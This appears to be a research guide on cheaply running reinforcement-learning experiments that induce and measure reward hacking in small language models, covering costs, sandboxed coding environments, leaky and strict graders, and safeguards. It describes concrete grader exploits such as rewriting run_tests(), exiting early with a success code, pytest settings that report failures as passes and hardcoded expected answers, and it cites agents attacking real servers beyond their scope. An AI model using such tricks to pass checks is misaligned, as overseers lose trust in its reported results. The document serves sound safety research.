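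Wong's rented run cost $0.52 per million tokens if every answer reached the length cap, but $2.00 if answers averaged 400 tokens. A hosted service doesn't charge for processors that sit idle during a slow answer, so its price compares best when a rented machine would be underused. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. Huynh's company competes with Tinker, but the estimate fits the general pattern that rented processors are cheap when kept busy.

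The bigger problem for safety work is limited access to the model's internals. Tinker trains only with LoRA, and none of its four operations returns activations, so a researcher cannot add a penalty based on an internal probe or steer activations while the policy generates. Users can download checkpoints and examine activations afterwards on their own hardware. This is enough to study what changed between two checkpoints, but not to run experiments in which the internals affect training. Researchers who plan to train a model to misbehave should first check the provider's terms.

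Researchers can limit their dependence on a training service by writing scripts that also run elsewhere. SkyRL has supported Tinker's interface since February 2026, so a script written for Tinker can also run on local GPUs. A researcher could test the reward on Tinker, then switch to local GPUs when the experiment needs activations or full fine-tuning.

### Software faults that look like findings

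The trainer and the inference engine can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they do the arithmetic in different orders and at different precision. GRPO sets the size of each policy update by comparing these probabilities, so a numerical error can look like a real change in the policy.

Rounding can enlarge small numerical differences between the trainer and the inference engine. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score called a logit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart. If the trainer computes a logit of 20.06 and the inference engine computes 20.07, these round to 20 and 20.125. Rounding therefore raises the difference in the token's odds from 1% to 13%. GRPO often clips probability changes at 20%, so rounding alone could account for more than half of that range.

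Khatri and colleagues tested a fix that computes the logits in 32-bit precision in both programs. With a GRPO-like method on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fix raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three runs with the same settings suggested an error margin of about 0.02, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who ran only the 16-bit version could have concluded that the model or the training method could solve at most about half the problems.

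The effect depended on the rest of the set-up. In the group's final recipe, which had a different loss and other changes, 32-bit logits made little difference for the same model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. A mismatch can therefore distort a comparison between two methods if it harms one more than the other. In a safety experiment, a safeguard might seem to prevent hacking when the numerical error had slowed all learning.

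Public bug reports give little warning of this mismatch. Among 7,075 public discussions about seven frameworks, Pan found 48 reports of training failures. Twelve of the failures were attributed to the mismatch, and 23 were collapses with no known cause. TRL now corrects for the mismatch by default through reweighting when vLLM generates the rollouts, but this does not remove the mismatch itself.

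### Checks before trusting a result

Most of these checks take a few steps. At the pace of Wong's run, five steps cost about $1.

- Set the learning rate to zero and compare the trainer's probability for each generated token with the inference engine's. The ratios should be close to 1. Record the largest deviations as well as the average, then repeat with 32-bit logits.
- After one real update, compare the two programs again. A large gap may mean that the new weights, or the LoRA adapter, never reached the inference engine.
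- Give every rollout the same reward and set the KL penalty to zero. All advantages are then zero, so the weights should stay the same apart from any weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights slightly at each update.
- Train on a task that others have already shown the model can learn, such as Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B. If the reward doesn't rise, a failure to learn hacking with the same software means little.
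- For LoRA, try several learning rates before concluding that the policy cannot learn a behaviour. Thinking Machines warns that people often keep the rate they used for full fine-tuning, which is about ten times too low.
- Repeat a short asynchronous run synchronously. If the hacking rate differs by more than it does between seeds, old rollouts may be affecting the result.
- Track the share of answers that reach the length cap. Khatri and colleagues' starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were cut off.

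Checking a study's main result in a second training framework is a stronger test than running another seed, because another run on the same software repeats any fault in it.

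## Building and running environments for coding and agent tasks

In most of the runs described so far, the policy wrote a single answer and a program graded it. In an agent task, the policy works over many turns. It issues a command, such as listing files or running a test, reads the output and chooses the next command. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that attempts cannot change each other's files. The task, its tools, the sandbox and the grader together make up an environment.

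Environments add a one-time cost and a cost for each run to a study. The one-time cost covers collecting or writing tasks and checking that a model can solve them and that the graders work. Researchers can then reuse the tasks for every seed. The cost for each run covers CPU cores, storage and the time GPUs spend waiting for sandboxes.

### What a software-repair task contains

Most open collections for coding agents use the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from GitHub. Each task has a snapshot of a project's code, a description of the bug, a reference solution and a container image, which is a file system with the right versions of the required software. It also has two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail until someone fixes the bug, while pass-to-pass tests pass from the start and catch fixes that break something else. Scale-SWE, introduced in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*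 (2026), has a mean of 5.69 fail-to-pass tests and a median of 68 pass-to-pass tests per task.

The hardest part of building a coding environment is often installing an old version of a project so that its tests run. Pipelines differ mainly in how they automate or avoid this step.

### What automated pipelines cost and yield

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) prepared each project once and then put many bugs into it. An agent had up to 100 steps to install the project's latest version and run its tests. A person then spent about seven minutes per project checking the installation and another minute on a program that reads the test output. The group generated candidate bugs in several ways and kept those that broke at least one passing test. It made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects for $1,360 in model calls, or 2.7 cents per task, and about 20 hours of one person's labour.

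The cost of a usable task is the cost of a candidate divided by the share of candidates that broke a test. To compare how useful the types of task were, the group fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions to each type and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Cost per usable task | Solve rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
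| Automatic edits, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 0 | 0 | 8.6% |
| A model inserts a bug | 56.0% | 0.38 cents | 0.7 cents | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93 cents | 11 cents | 8.8% |
| A model undoes a real past change | 33.8% | 5.53 cents | 16 cents | 9.2% |

The solve rates have margins of error of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the free edits were about as useful as the 16-cent tasks. That result comes from fine-tuning and may not hold for reinforcement learning. According to *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, the bugs in SWE-smith are mostly logic errors and rarely involve mismatched interfaces between parts of a large program. This matters for a study of realistic engineering, but probably less for a study of whether a policy tampers with tests. The $1,360 covers bug descriptions for only about 10,000 tasks. Describing the rest at the reported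 2.54 cents each would add about $1,000.

Collecting real bugs has a lower yield. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) started from 29.5 million GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes). Requiring tests, a linked bug report and a sufficiently active project left 583,809 candidates from 21,692 projects. An agent tried once to install each project and succeeded with around 20% of them, which left 41,349 tasks with a working fail-to-pass test. Three judge models then rejected tasks with unclear descriptions, and three reruns exposed unstable tests, which reduced the total to 32,079, or 5.5% of the candidates.

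The agent's model calls cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per final task. Building the container images took 26,400 hours of machine time, about 50 minutes per final task, most of it on candidates that later failed. Retrying the installation would have raised the yield. In a separate test on 103 projects, the best agent succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. Each attempt cost about 9 cents, so a researcher who needs one particular project can afford ten.

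*Feyospace-v1* (2026), which trained models for cybersecurity, got a valid environment from 79.0% of 27,502 candidates. It started from existing collections of coding tasks, and its agent kept revising each environment until the tests ran. A strong model handled the first task in each project, and cheaper models reused its files as examples for later ones. The difference between 79.0% and 5.5% probably reflects the starting material at least as much as the quality of the agents.

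Terminal tasks, such as repairing a broken software installation, take more tokens to create. *CLI-Gym* (2026) describes a pipeline that made 1,655 of them from 29 projects using 2.3 billion tokens, about 1.4 million per task. At the 41 cents per million tokens implied by Badertdinov and colleagues' costs, the total would be about $930, or 56 cents per task. By comparison, 93 people contributed the 229 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a well-known benchmark.

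### Which open collections to reuse

Two older collections, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, contain few tasks but take up several terabytes. SWE-smith stores one image per project instead of one per task, so it needs 6 megabytes per task, compared with 2.5 gigabytes in SWE-Gym.

| Collection | Tasks | Projects | Origin of the bugs | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 11 | real | 6 TB |
| R2E-Gym, subset | 4,600 | 10 | synthetic | 4 TB |
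| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 128 | both | 0.3 TB |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | real | 29 TB |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | 5,200 | real | |

Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks with installation instructions and descriptions that a model wrote from the original code change. They consider these less reliable. In a sample of 509 descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution.

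Many of these tasks are too hard for a small policy. The same group tested seven models on 300 tasks from its main collection. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 25.2% on a single attempt, and gpt-oss-120b solved 8.8%. An 8-billion-parameter policy would probably solve far fewer, and it would learn nothing from groups of rollouts that all fail. Short programming problems suit models of this size better, and SWE-smith's single-function bugs are a possible next step.

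Reflection AI reused the five collections above and two others to train its model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open environments needed extensive filtering for quality and difficulty, and none of the open terminal tasks the company examined met its standard. Across all subjects, the company cut several million candidate tasks to nearly one million.

### What commercial tasks cost

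Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, around the start of 2026. Several gave a price of $200 to $2,000 per task, and one said that $20,000 was possible but rare. Two vendor founders estimated that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. For computer-use tasks, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks costs $100 per task, plus the cost of writing each one.

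Vendors justify such prices by comparing them with the cost of the compute each task uses. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by the task vendor Mechanize, assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts per task and $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task in each training run, or $2,400 over five runs. The $15 price is what outside customers pay and includes the provider's margin, so a model developer's own cost is probably lower.

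The argument does not apply to small studies. In Wong's project, a group of 16 short rollouts cost about 1.3 cents. Buying 500 tasks at $200 each would cost $100,000 to supply runs that cost $41. Much of the price also pays for resistance to reward hacking, which a study of reward hacking may not want. The interviewees consistently named this resistance as a key quality of a good task, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". A safety researcher who plans to leave a loophole in the grader can skip some of that work, but still has to find any unintended loopholes.

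### Checking the tasks

According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), pipelines that rely on a program's exit code, the number that reports whether it finished successfully, can accept environments in which the intended tests never run. Reading the result of each named test avoids this.

Reflection AI's checks for terminal tasks are a useful example, and the simplest need no GPU. A script containing the reference solution had to earn a reward of 1.0 in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn 0.0 in all five. The company then discarded tasks that a strong model could not solve in a set number of attempts. It also gave an adversarial agent a list of known hacks, told it to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and removed every task on which the agent succeeded. Safety researchers can use the same kind of agent to find tasks with loopholes worth studying.

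Tests can also require details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, so a correct solution fails. Badertdinov and colleagues used a model to flag tasks with this or similar problems. Among tasks of similar size, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the unflagged tasks and 4% of the flagged ones, with three attempts per task.

### Where the time goes in an agentic training step

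In the RollArt paper, Gao, Zhao and colleagues also timed the steps of a run that trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench tasks. The run used 32 Nvidia H800s, a batch of 128 and a context of up to 32,000 tokens. Agents take 30 to 50 turns on these tasks. The average step took 366 seconds, measured over five steps in which every environment worked.

| Part of the step | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 198 |
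| Updating the weights | 23% | 84 |
| Starting the environments | 15% | 55 |
| Other work | 8% | 29 |

Generation takes a smaller share here than in most of the single-turn runs described earlier, so faster generation helps less.

Starting an environment means downloading its container image and launching the container. In five other steps, some environments timed out, and the average step time rose to 513 seconds. Start-up took 78% of the rollout phase in these steps. The remaining 22% is less than the 198 seconds that generation took in a normal step, so either start-up partly overlapped with generation or the failed attempts produced less text. Long start-up failures occurred in about one in ten steps of the group's production runs. At that rate, they would lengthen the average step by only 4%, but the longest step in one large production run took an hour and a half.

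The group traced most slow starts to many machines downloading images at once and to containers competing for cores and disk access. After it cached the images close to the machines, more than 99.99% of starts succeeded, nearly all within a minute.

Two scheduling changes also helped. When a system collects the policy's commands into batches, every attempt waits at each turn for the slowest sandbox. Letting each attempt proceed independently made steps 1.23 to 2.27 times faster in a test with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn. The system can also start more attempts than it needs and stop the rest once enough have finished, which made rollouts up to 1.62 times faster on a mathematics task. Stopping the slower attempts can bias a study of cheating, however. If replacing the tests takes three turns and an honest repair takes forty, hacks will be overrepresented among the attempts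 that finish first.

If the batch of 128 counts rollouts, one step used 3.25 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 GPU-minutes per rollout. At the late-2025 H200 price of $3.43 per GPU-hour, which is only a stand-in for the H800 price, a step costs $11 and a 200-step run costs $2,230. Wong's 200 steps of single-turn coding cost $41, with a smaller model and twice as many rollouts per step.

### Processor cores and the number of sandboxes

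One GPU can generate text for dozens of attempts at once, but each attempt's sandbox runs its own compiler, installer and tests on CPU cores. When there are too few cores, every command slows down and some time out. Demand is also uneven in synchronous training, where all the sandboxes start at the beginning of a step and many test suites run at once near the end.

If 256 attempts finish at about the same time and each test suite needs two minutes on one core, the tests need 512 core-minutes. That takes 2 minutes on 256 cores and 16 minutes on 32. Yang and colleagues set a two-minute limit for a test run. Wong found 32 cores enough for short single-turn tests, but 16 minutes is more than twice the length of the whole step that Gao, Zhao and colleagues timed.

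The number of sandboxes depends on how training is organised. If 256 rollouts start and finish together, 256 sandboxes are enough, because each can shut down before its grading sandbox starts. To keep 256 rollouts active at all times, the system needs others starting up and being graded in the background:

sandboxes = active rollouts × (start-up time + attempt time + grading time) ÷ attempt time

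With 55 seconds for start-up, 300 for the attempt and 60 for grading, this gives 256 × 415 ÷ 300, or about 354 sandboxes. At two cores and 4 gigabytes of memory each, they need 708 cores and 1.4 terabytes of memory. The attempt time, grading time and sandbox size are assumptions, so a researcher should replace them with measurements from a short trial. A sandbox uses almost no processor time while the policy is writing, so one core each may be enough if start-ups and test runs are spread out.

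Downloading images can also delay the start. SWE-rebench V2 images average about 0.9 gigabytes per task. If 256 attempts spread across 16 tasks each download their own copy, they transfer 231 gigabytes, which takes about three minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Downloading each of the 16 images once takes 12 seconds.

Saving money on CPU cores can easily cost more in idle GPU time. For the 200-step run above, 128 sandboxes with two cores each would use about 5,200 core-hours, or $208 at an assumed 4 cents per core-hour. One extra minute of waiting in every step would leave 32 GPUs idle for a total of 107 GPU-hours, which cost $366.

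Judge models can also waste GPUs. Gao, Zhao and colleagues set aside four of their 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which used 7.4% of those four GPUs' capacity. Sharing a judge among several jobs, or paying for one per call, avoids most of that waste.

### A grader that can be fooled and one that only audits

A study of reward hacking needs a grader with a known loophole and an independent way to tell when the policy has used it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used two graders for this. The leaky grader, which supplied the reward, ran each submission with pytest, a common Python testing tool, in a folder that contained files written by the policy. A submission could therefore pass by exiting early with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a settings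 file that reports failed tests as passed.

The strict grader never affected the reward. It loaded the solution in a separate process, called the function directly and compared the text of each result with the expected answer. None of these three tricks works there. The group counted a submission as a confirmed hack only under this rule:

confirmed hack = known trick in the code, and leaky grader passes, and strict grader fails

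Each condition rules out a different mistake. Code may contain a trick that never runs, or one that was unnecessary because the solution was correct. A submission can also pass the leaky grader and fail the strict one for a harmless reason. When EleutherAI counted hacks in one run by the raw difference between its two graders, many of the apparent hacks turned out to be genuine but buggy solutions that had passed weak tests.

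The rule misses tricks that are not on the list. For example, 600 of 1,000 submissions might pass the leaky grader, and 400 of those might also pass the strict one. If 150 of the other 200 contain a known trick, someone should read the remaining 50, because some may have passed weak tests and others may contain a new hack.

Some hacks can pass both the leaky and the strict grader. Hu and colleagues used the same test inputs for both, so a program that stored the expected answers passed both graders. They found that stored answers mostly explained why their trained Qwen models passed the strict grader at all. A strict grader should therefore include inputs that the leaky one doesn't use.

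Before training, three short scripts per task can check both graders.

| Script | Leaky grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 |
| Empty submission | 0 | 0 |
| Reference hack | 1 | 0 |

The strict grader adds little to the cost of a run. At 10 seconds on one core per submission, checking all 51,200 rollouts of a run like Wong's takes 142 core-hours, which costs less than $6 at 4 cents per core-hour. The grader can check saved submissions after training, so it need not slow the training steps. Its results should not influence the reward, the choice of checkpoint or the decision to stop, because the study would then be selecting partly on those results.

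Reflection AI instead used its second check to withhold reward from submissions that had passed the tests but that a judge model classified as successful hacks. This changes what the policy learns, so a safety study would compare runs with and without the safeguard.

Researchers can also reuse other people's environments that contain loopholes, as Khursheed and colleagues did. This saves most of the work of writing them, but the three scripts are still worth running on borrowed tasks.

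### Logs and isolation

A study should save every attempt, including failures and time-outs. A useful record has the full text, each command with its output and duration, the submitted files, both grades, the image used and the policy version. Even if all 128 rollouts in each of 200 steps filled the 32,000-token context, the text would take only about 3 gigabytes. With these records, a researcher who discovers a new trick late in the study can search for its first appearance without retraining.

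Isolation has to protect the grader from the policy, and other systems from both. Reflection AI copied only the submitted change into a new environment for grading, so nothing else the policy had altered in its sandbox could affect the result. It also removed later versions of the code from each project's history, because looking up the real fix is one of the easiest ways to cheat on a repair task. A deliberately exploitable grader has to accept some files from the policy, so it should run in a disposable sandbox with no passwords or network access.

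An ordinary container shares its host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Reflection AI first used gVisor, software that sits between the container and the kernel. Some complex tasks did not work properly under gVisor, and the company moved those to Kata Containers, which gives each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Reflection AI needed more than 20 clusters for its sandboxes, partly because a single cluster's control software could not create them fast enough. A study with a few hundred sandboxes still needs the isolation, though not at that scale. Khursheed and colleagues cite cases of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's servers after noting in their reasoning that this was out of scope, and of a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

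### Common failures and their symptoms

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky tests, which pass or fail by chance | Identical submissions get different grades | Rerun the reference solution many times and drop unstable tasks |
| Tests that never run | The empty submission passes | Read the result of each named test |
| Accidental loophole | Reward jumps, and the leaky and strict graders disagree with no known trick in the code | Read the passing submissions, then repair the grader or add the trick to the list |
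| Leaked solution | The policy passes after a few turns spent on old files or project history | Delete the history and leftover files |
| Slow or failed start-up | Some attempts contain no commands, and failures cluster on certain machines | Store images nearby and exclude these attempts from training |
| Task that no rollout solves | Every reward in the group is 0 | Try a stronger model and compare the tests with the description |

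A few reruns catch only the worst flaky tests. If a test fails a correct solution 5% of the time, the solution still passes three reruns in a row 86% of the time, and five in a row 77% of the time. In a group of eight correct attempts, the chance that at least one fails is 34%. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, so the update strongly lowers the probability of a correct answer. An environment that fails to start has the same effect if the software scores the attempt as 0, so such attempts should be left out of the group.

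Deciding whether to keep a task that no rollout solves takes more judgment. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That threshold suits large groups, because at a 2% solve rate a group of 128 rollouts contains at least one success 92% of the time, while a group of 16 does so only 28% of the time. A small study with groups of that size should therefore choose easier tasks.

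Impossible tasks can be useful in a study of cheating, because a model can earn the reward only by hacking. Reflection AI removed them partly for that reason. A safety researcher might keep some on purpose, label them in the logs to distinguish them from tasks that are impossible by accident, and report the hacking rate on solvable tasks separately.

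## Producing reward hacking in small models

In some published set-ups with a loophole in the grader, every run ended in hacking, while in others, models from the same family hardly hacked at all. Comparing these set-ups helps separate the effect of the baseline hacking rate from the effect of the reward for honest attempts.

### One loophole in every problem

In December 2025, Wong's group published the recipe for the 12-GPU-hour run used above as the worked example of cost. The group trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, after removing those the model solved in all 16 attempts. The untrained model solved the remaining problems about 20% of the time. The group told the model in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer, but not that the grader would run the model's own version if its code defined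 one. A passing answer earned 3 points, and correctly formatted code earned 0.5.

The group counted an answer as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones. In every run with the loophole open, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. The group then tested the models on 113 new problems, renaming the test function so that memorising run_tests() would not help. Models trained with the loophole open hacked in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the test function. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0%.

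Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced the test function, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. A step has 256 rollouts, so the expected number per step is

256 × 0.0009 = 0.23

or one about every four steps. This is a rough figure. Ten answers to each of 113 problems make 1,130 answers, and a single case among 1,130 gives 0.09%. One case is compatible with true rates from about 0.002% to 0.5%, or 0.006 to 1.3 per step. Since every run found the hack, the true rate is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range. The 0.09% also includes failed attempts, which earn no more than any other wrong answer.

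A few hacks are enough to teach the policy to hack because GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group. If one hack is the only success among 16 rollouts, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If three other rollouts solve the problem honestly, all four successes get +1.73, so hacks are reinforced most strongly on problems the policy cannot solve. The same hack also works across problems, since an empty test function passes on all 992.

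Hacks had to grow from 0.09% of rollouts to something like 20% to overtake the correct answers. That is about eight doublings in 80 to 100 steps, or one every 10 to 13 steps on average. A hack that started ten times rarer, at 0.009% of rollouts, would need three more doublings, and the policy would take 43 steps on average to produce the first one. A 200-step run might then end before hacking became common.

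### How much the baseline rate matters

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a much cheaper way to watch a rare behaviour spread. The company planted a secret bonus for a particular word in the reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was writing stories about an ancient forest or short texts that had to satisfy listed rules. The reward was

(1 − w) × score on the visible task + w × (1 if the word appears, otherwise 0)

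where w is the weight of the bonus. No prompt mentioned the bonus. Runs lasted 100 steps with a batch of 128, and the company put the cost at $0.64 and 30 minutes. Prime Intellect sells compute and hosted training, so it gains from showing that such experiments are cheap, but the price is plausible for so small a model and such short answers.

For the forest stories, the company repeated the run with six different words.

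| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but even the rarest spread. Prime Intellect's conclusion that the baseline matters less below 1% is less well supported, because going from 0.16% to 0.31% saved more than 55 steps. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 stories and found the three rarest once, twice and three times. Those counts are too small to establish which of the three was rarest.

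A planted bonus is also simpler to exploit than a loophole, because the policy doesn't have to write working code or get past any check. Including the word "copper" in a story barely hurts performance on the visible task. The experiment therefore measures how quickly training amplifies a rare rewarded feature, not how hard it is to carry out a hack. Rewarding "Tuesday" also raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, apparently because the model moved to a different kind of story.

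The initial hacking rate predicts the onset of hacking much less well once other conditions vary. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in 325 runs, using about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours, or about 28 per run. They defined onset as the first step in which at least half of the rollouts hack. Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach onset than others with a lower one. For the same starting policy, onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt, with more rollouts leading to earlier onset.

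Onset also varied between seeds. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. They also fitted a simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. After they measured the 4-billion-parameter model's initial behaviour, the simulator predicted that model's onset with an error of 11.3%. If other groups can reproduce this, a researcher could save compute by using runs on a tiny model to choose settings for a larger one. The simulator assumes the same pool of problems, so it cannot predict what will happen with a new loophole.

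### Honest reward competes with the hack

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a reward hack that failed at first and later succeeded. They let Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite run_tests() on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose these models because both predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in post-training, so neither should have already learned to hack from such training. The rewards, learning rate, 200 steps and 16 × 16 rollouts match Wong's recipe. They don't report their compute use, but scaling Wong's run to their cap of 2,048 tokens gives about 16 H200 GPU-hours.

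With both models and all five seeds, training went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests contained checks that the policy's own solution failed. The attempts earned nothing extra.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. It seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, rewriting returned in a different form. The new test functions printed results without checking them, so they always passed, and hacks soon dominated.

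Attempted hacking had declined by step 20, but by the end of training Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of answers and Llama in 78.9%. Stopping at step 20 could have led someone to conclude that training had removed the hacking. With the loophole closed at test time, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of new problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the second phase taught the model what a passing answer looks like, which prepared it for the better hack. A simpler explanation may be that tests that only print were rare at first and spread because each one earned full reward. The second phase would then be the roughly 25 steps they took to become common enough to notice.

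They have stronger evidence that hacking returns when honest reward is scarce. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each step's update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner hacking took over in both models.

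Other results also link harder tasks to more reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the follow-up to Wong's project, reports that including easier problems can reduce hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five large models without training them, and most hacked more often as the tasks became harder.

Prime Intellect's experiments seem at first to contradict this, because the model also learned the hack faster when the task was too easy. The company rewarded the model for using the word "silver" and changed only how it scored the visible writing task.

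| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

In the coding tasks, a hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, so a policy that can already solve the problem gains nothing by hacking. The bonus for "silver" is instead added to the visible score, so when every answer earns a perfect visible score, only the word makes one rollout's reward differ from another's. If the trainer normalises advantages within the group, as GRPO does, the word then has its full effect however small its weight w. The same happens when every visible score is 0. A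 researcher who wants this kind of bonus to spread can therefore make the visible task very easy or very hard, whereas a loophole that replaces honest work requires hard problems.

In one of the company's runs, a rule meant to block a hack backfired. The rule banned words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". It made a high visible score harder to reach, and the policy used "silver" more than before.

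### Seeding the hack with a few examples

*Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic puzzle in two editable files, is another way to produce hacking when reinforcement learning alone does not. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding them only for passing the tests and using the right format. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

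Each run made five passes over up to 4,000 puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle on each pass. That is up to 160,000 rollouts, about three times as many as Wong's run. No experiment took longer than 60 hours on two Nvidia A40s, or 120 GPU-hours. The A40 is older and slower than the H200.

Fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, 1.2% of which were cheating, changed the result for several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. When the group removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to hack and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

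The proportion of cheating examples mattered more than their number. The first dataset contained about 187 of them. The group then built sets of 2,000 solutions with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating. The 5% set had 100 cheating examples, yet Llama-3.2-3B trained on it eventually hacked about 80% of the time. Higher proportions made hacking start sooner. Qwen2.5-3B trained on the 5% set hacked about 19% of the time, while the instruction-tuned model reached about 60% with no examples. The honest solutions may have made Qwen2.5-3B better at the puzzle and so reduced its need to cheat.

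Hacking learned on the puzzle also appeared in ordinary programming. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B hacked in 4% of its solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. After training, it hacked in 41%. The model wrote the expected answers into its code rather than replacing the tests as it had on the puzzle. A judge model labelled these cases, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

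| Recipe | Models | Task and loophole | Length | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's group | Qwen3-4B | LeetCode, answer can redefine the test function | 200 steps | 0.09% to about 79% | 12 H200 GPU-hours |
| Prime Intellect | Llama-3.2-1B | stories and short texts, bonus for a secret word | 100 steps | half of stories by step 11 to 45 for four rare words | $0.64 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | eight models, 3B to 8B | Countdown, puzzle and tests both editable | five passes over up to 4,000 puzzles | two of eight hack without examples | at most 120 A40 GPU-hours |
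| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | LeetCode, answer can rewrite the test function | 200 steps | 99.9% and 78.9% | not stated |

### Penalties, screening and prompts

Once a recipe produces hacking reliably, researchers can use it to test safeguards. Wong's group compared two that depend on a detector: a penalty, which subtracts points from the reward of flagged rollouts, and screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. With a perfect detector, hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than those trained with the loophole closed.

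Imperfect detectors gave less consistent results. The group flipped some of the perfect detector's labels to simulate 90% and 70% accuracy, and also tried a judge model and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. Most runs either showed little or no hacking or reached hacking rates of 40% to 60%. Across all detectors, hacking passed 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. However, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did at the same detector accuracy.

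The one penalty failure has a simple arithmetic explanation. A hack that escapes detection earns 3.5 points, including the format reward, and a wrong answer earns 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

which is still more than a wrong answer. On a problem that the policy can't solve, hacking therefore remains the better choice. The penalty has to exceed 3 ÷ 0.9, or 3.33, before the average hack earns less than a wrong answer. A penalty of 4 brings it down to −0.1, though it also hits harder when the detector flags an honest solution by mistake.

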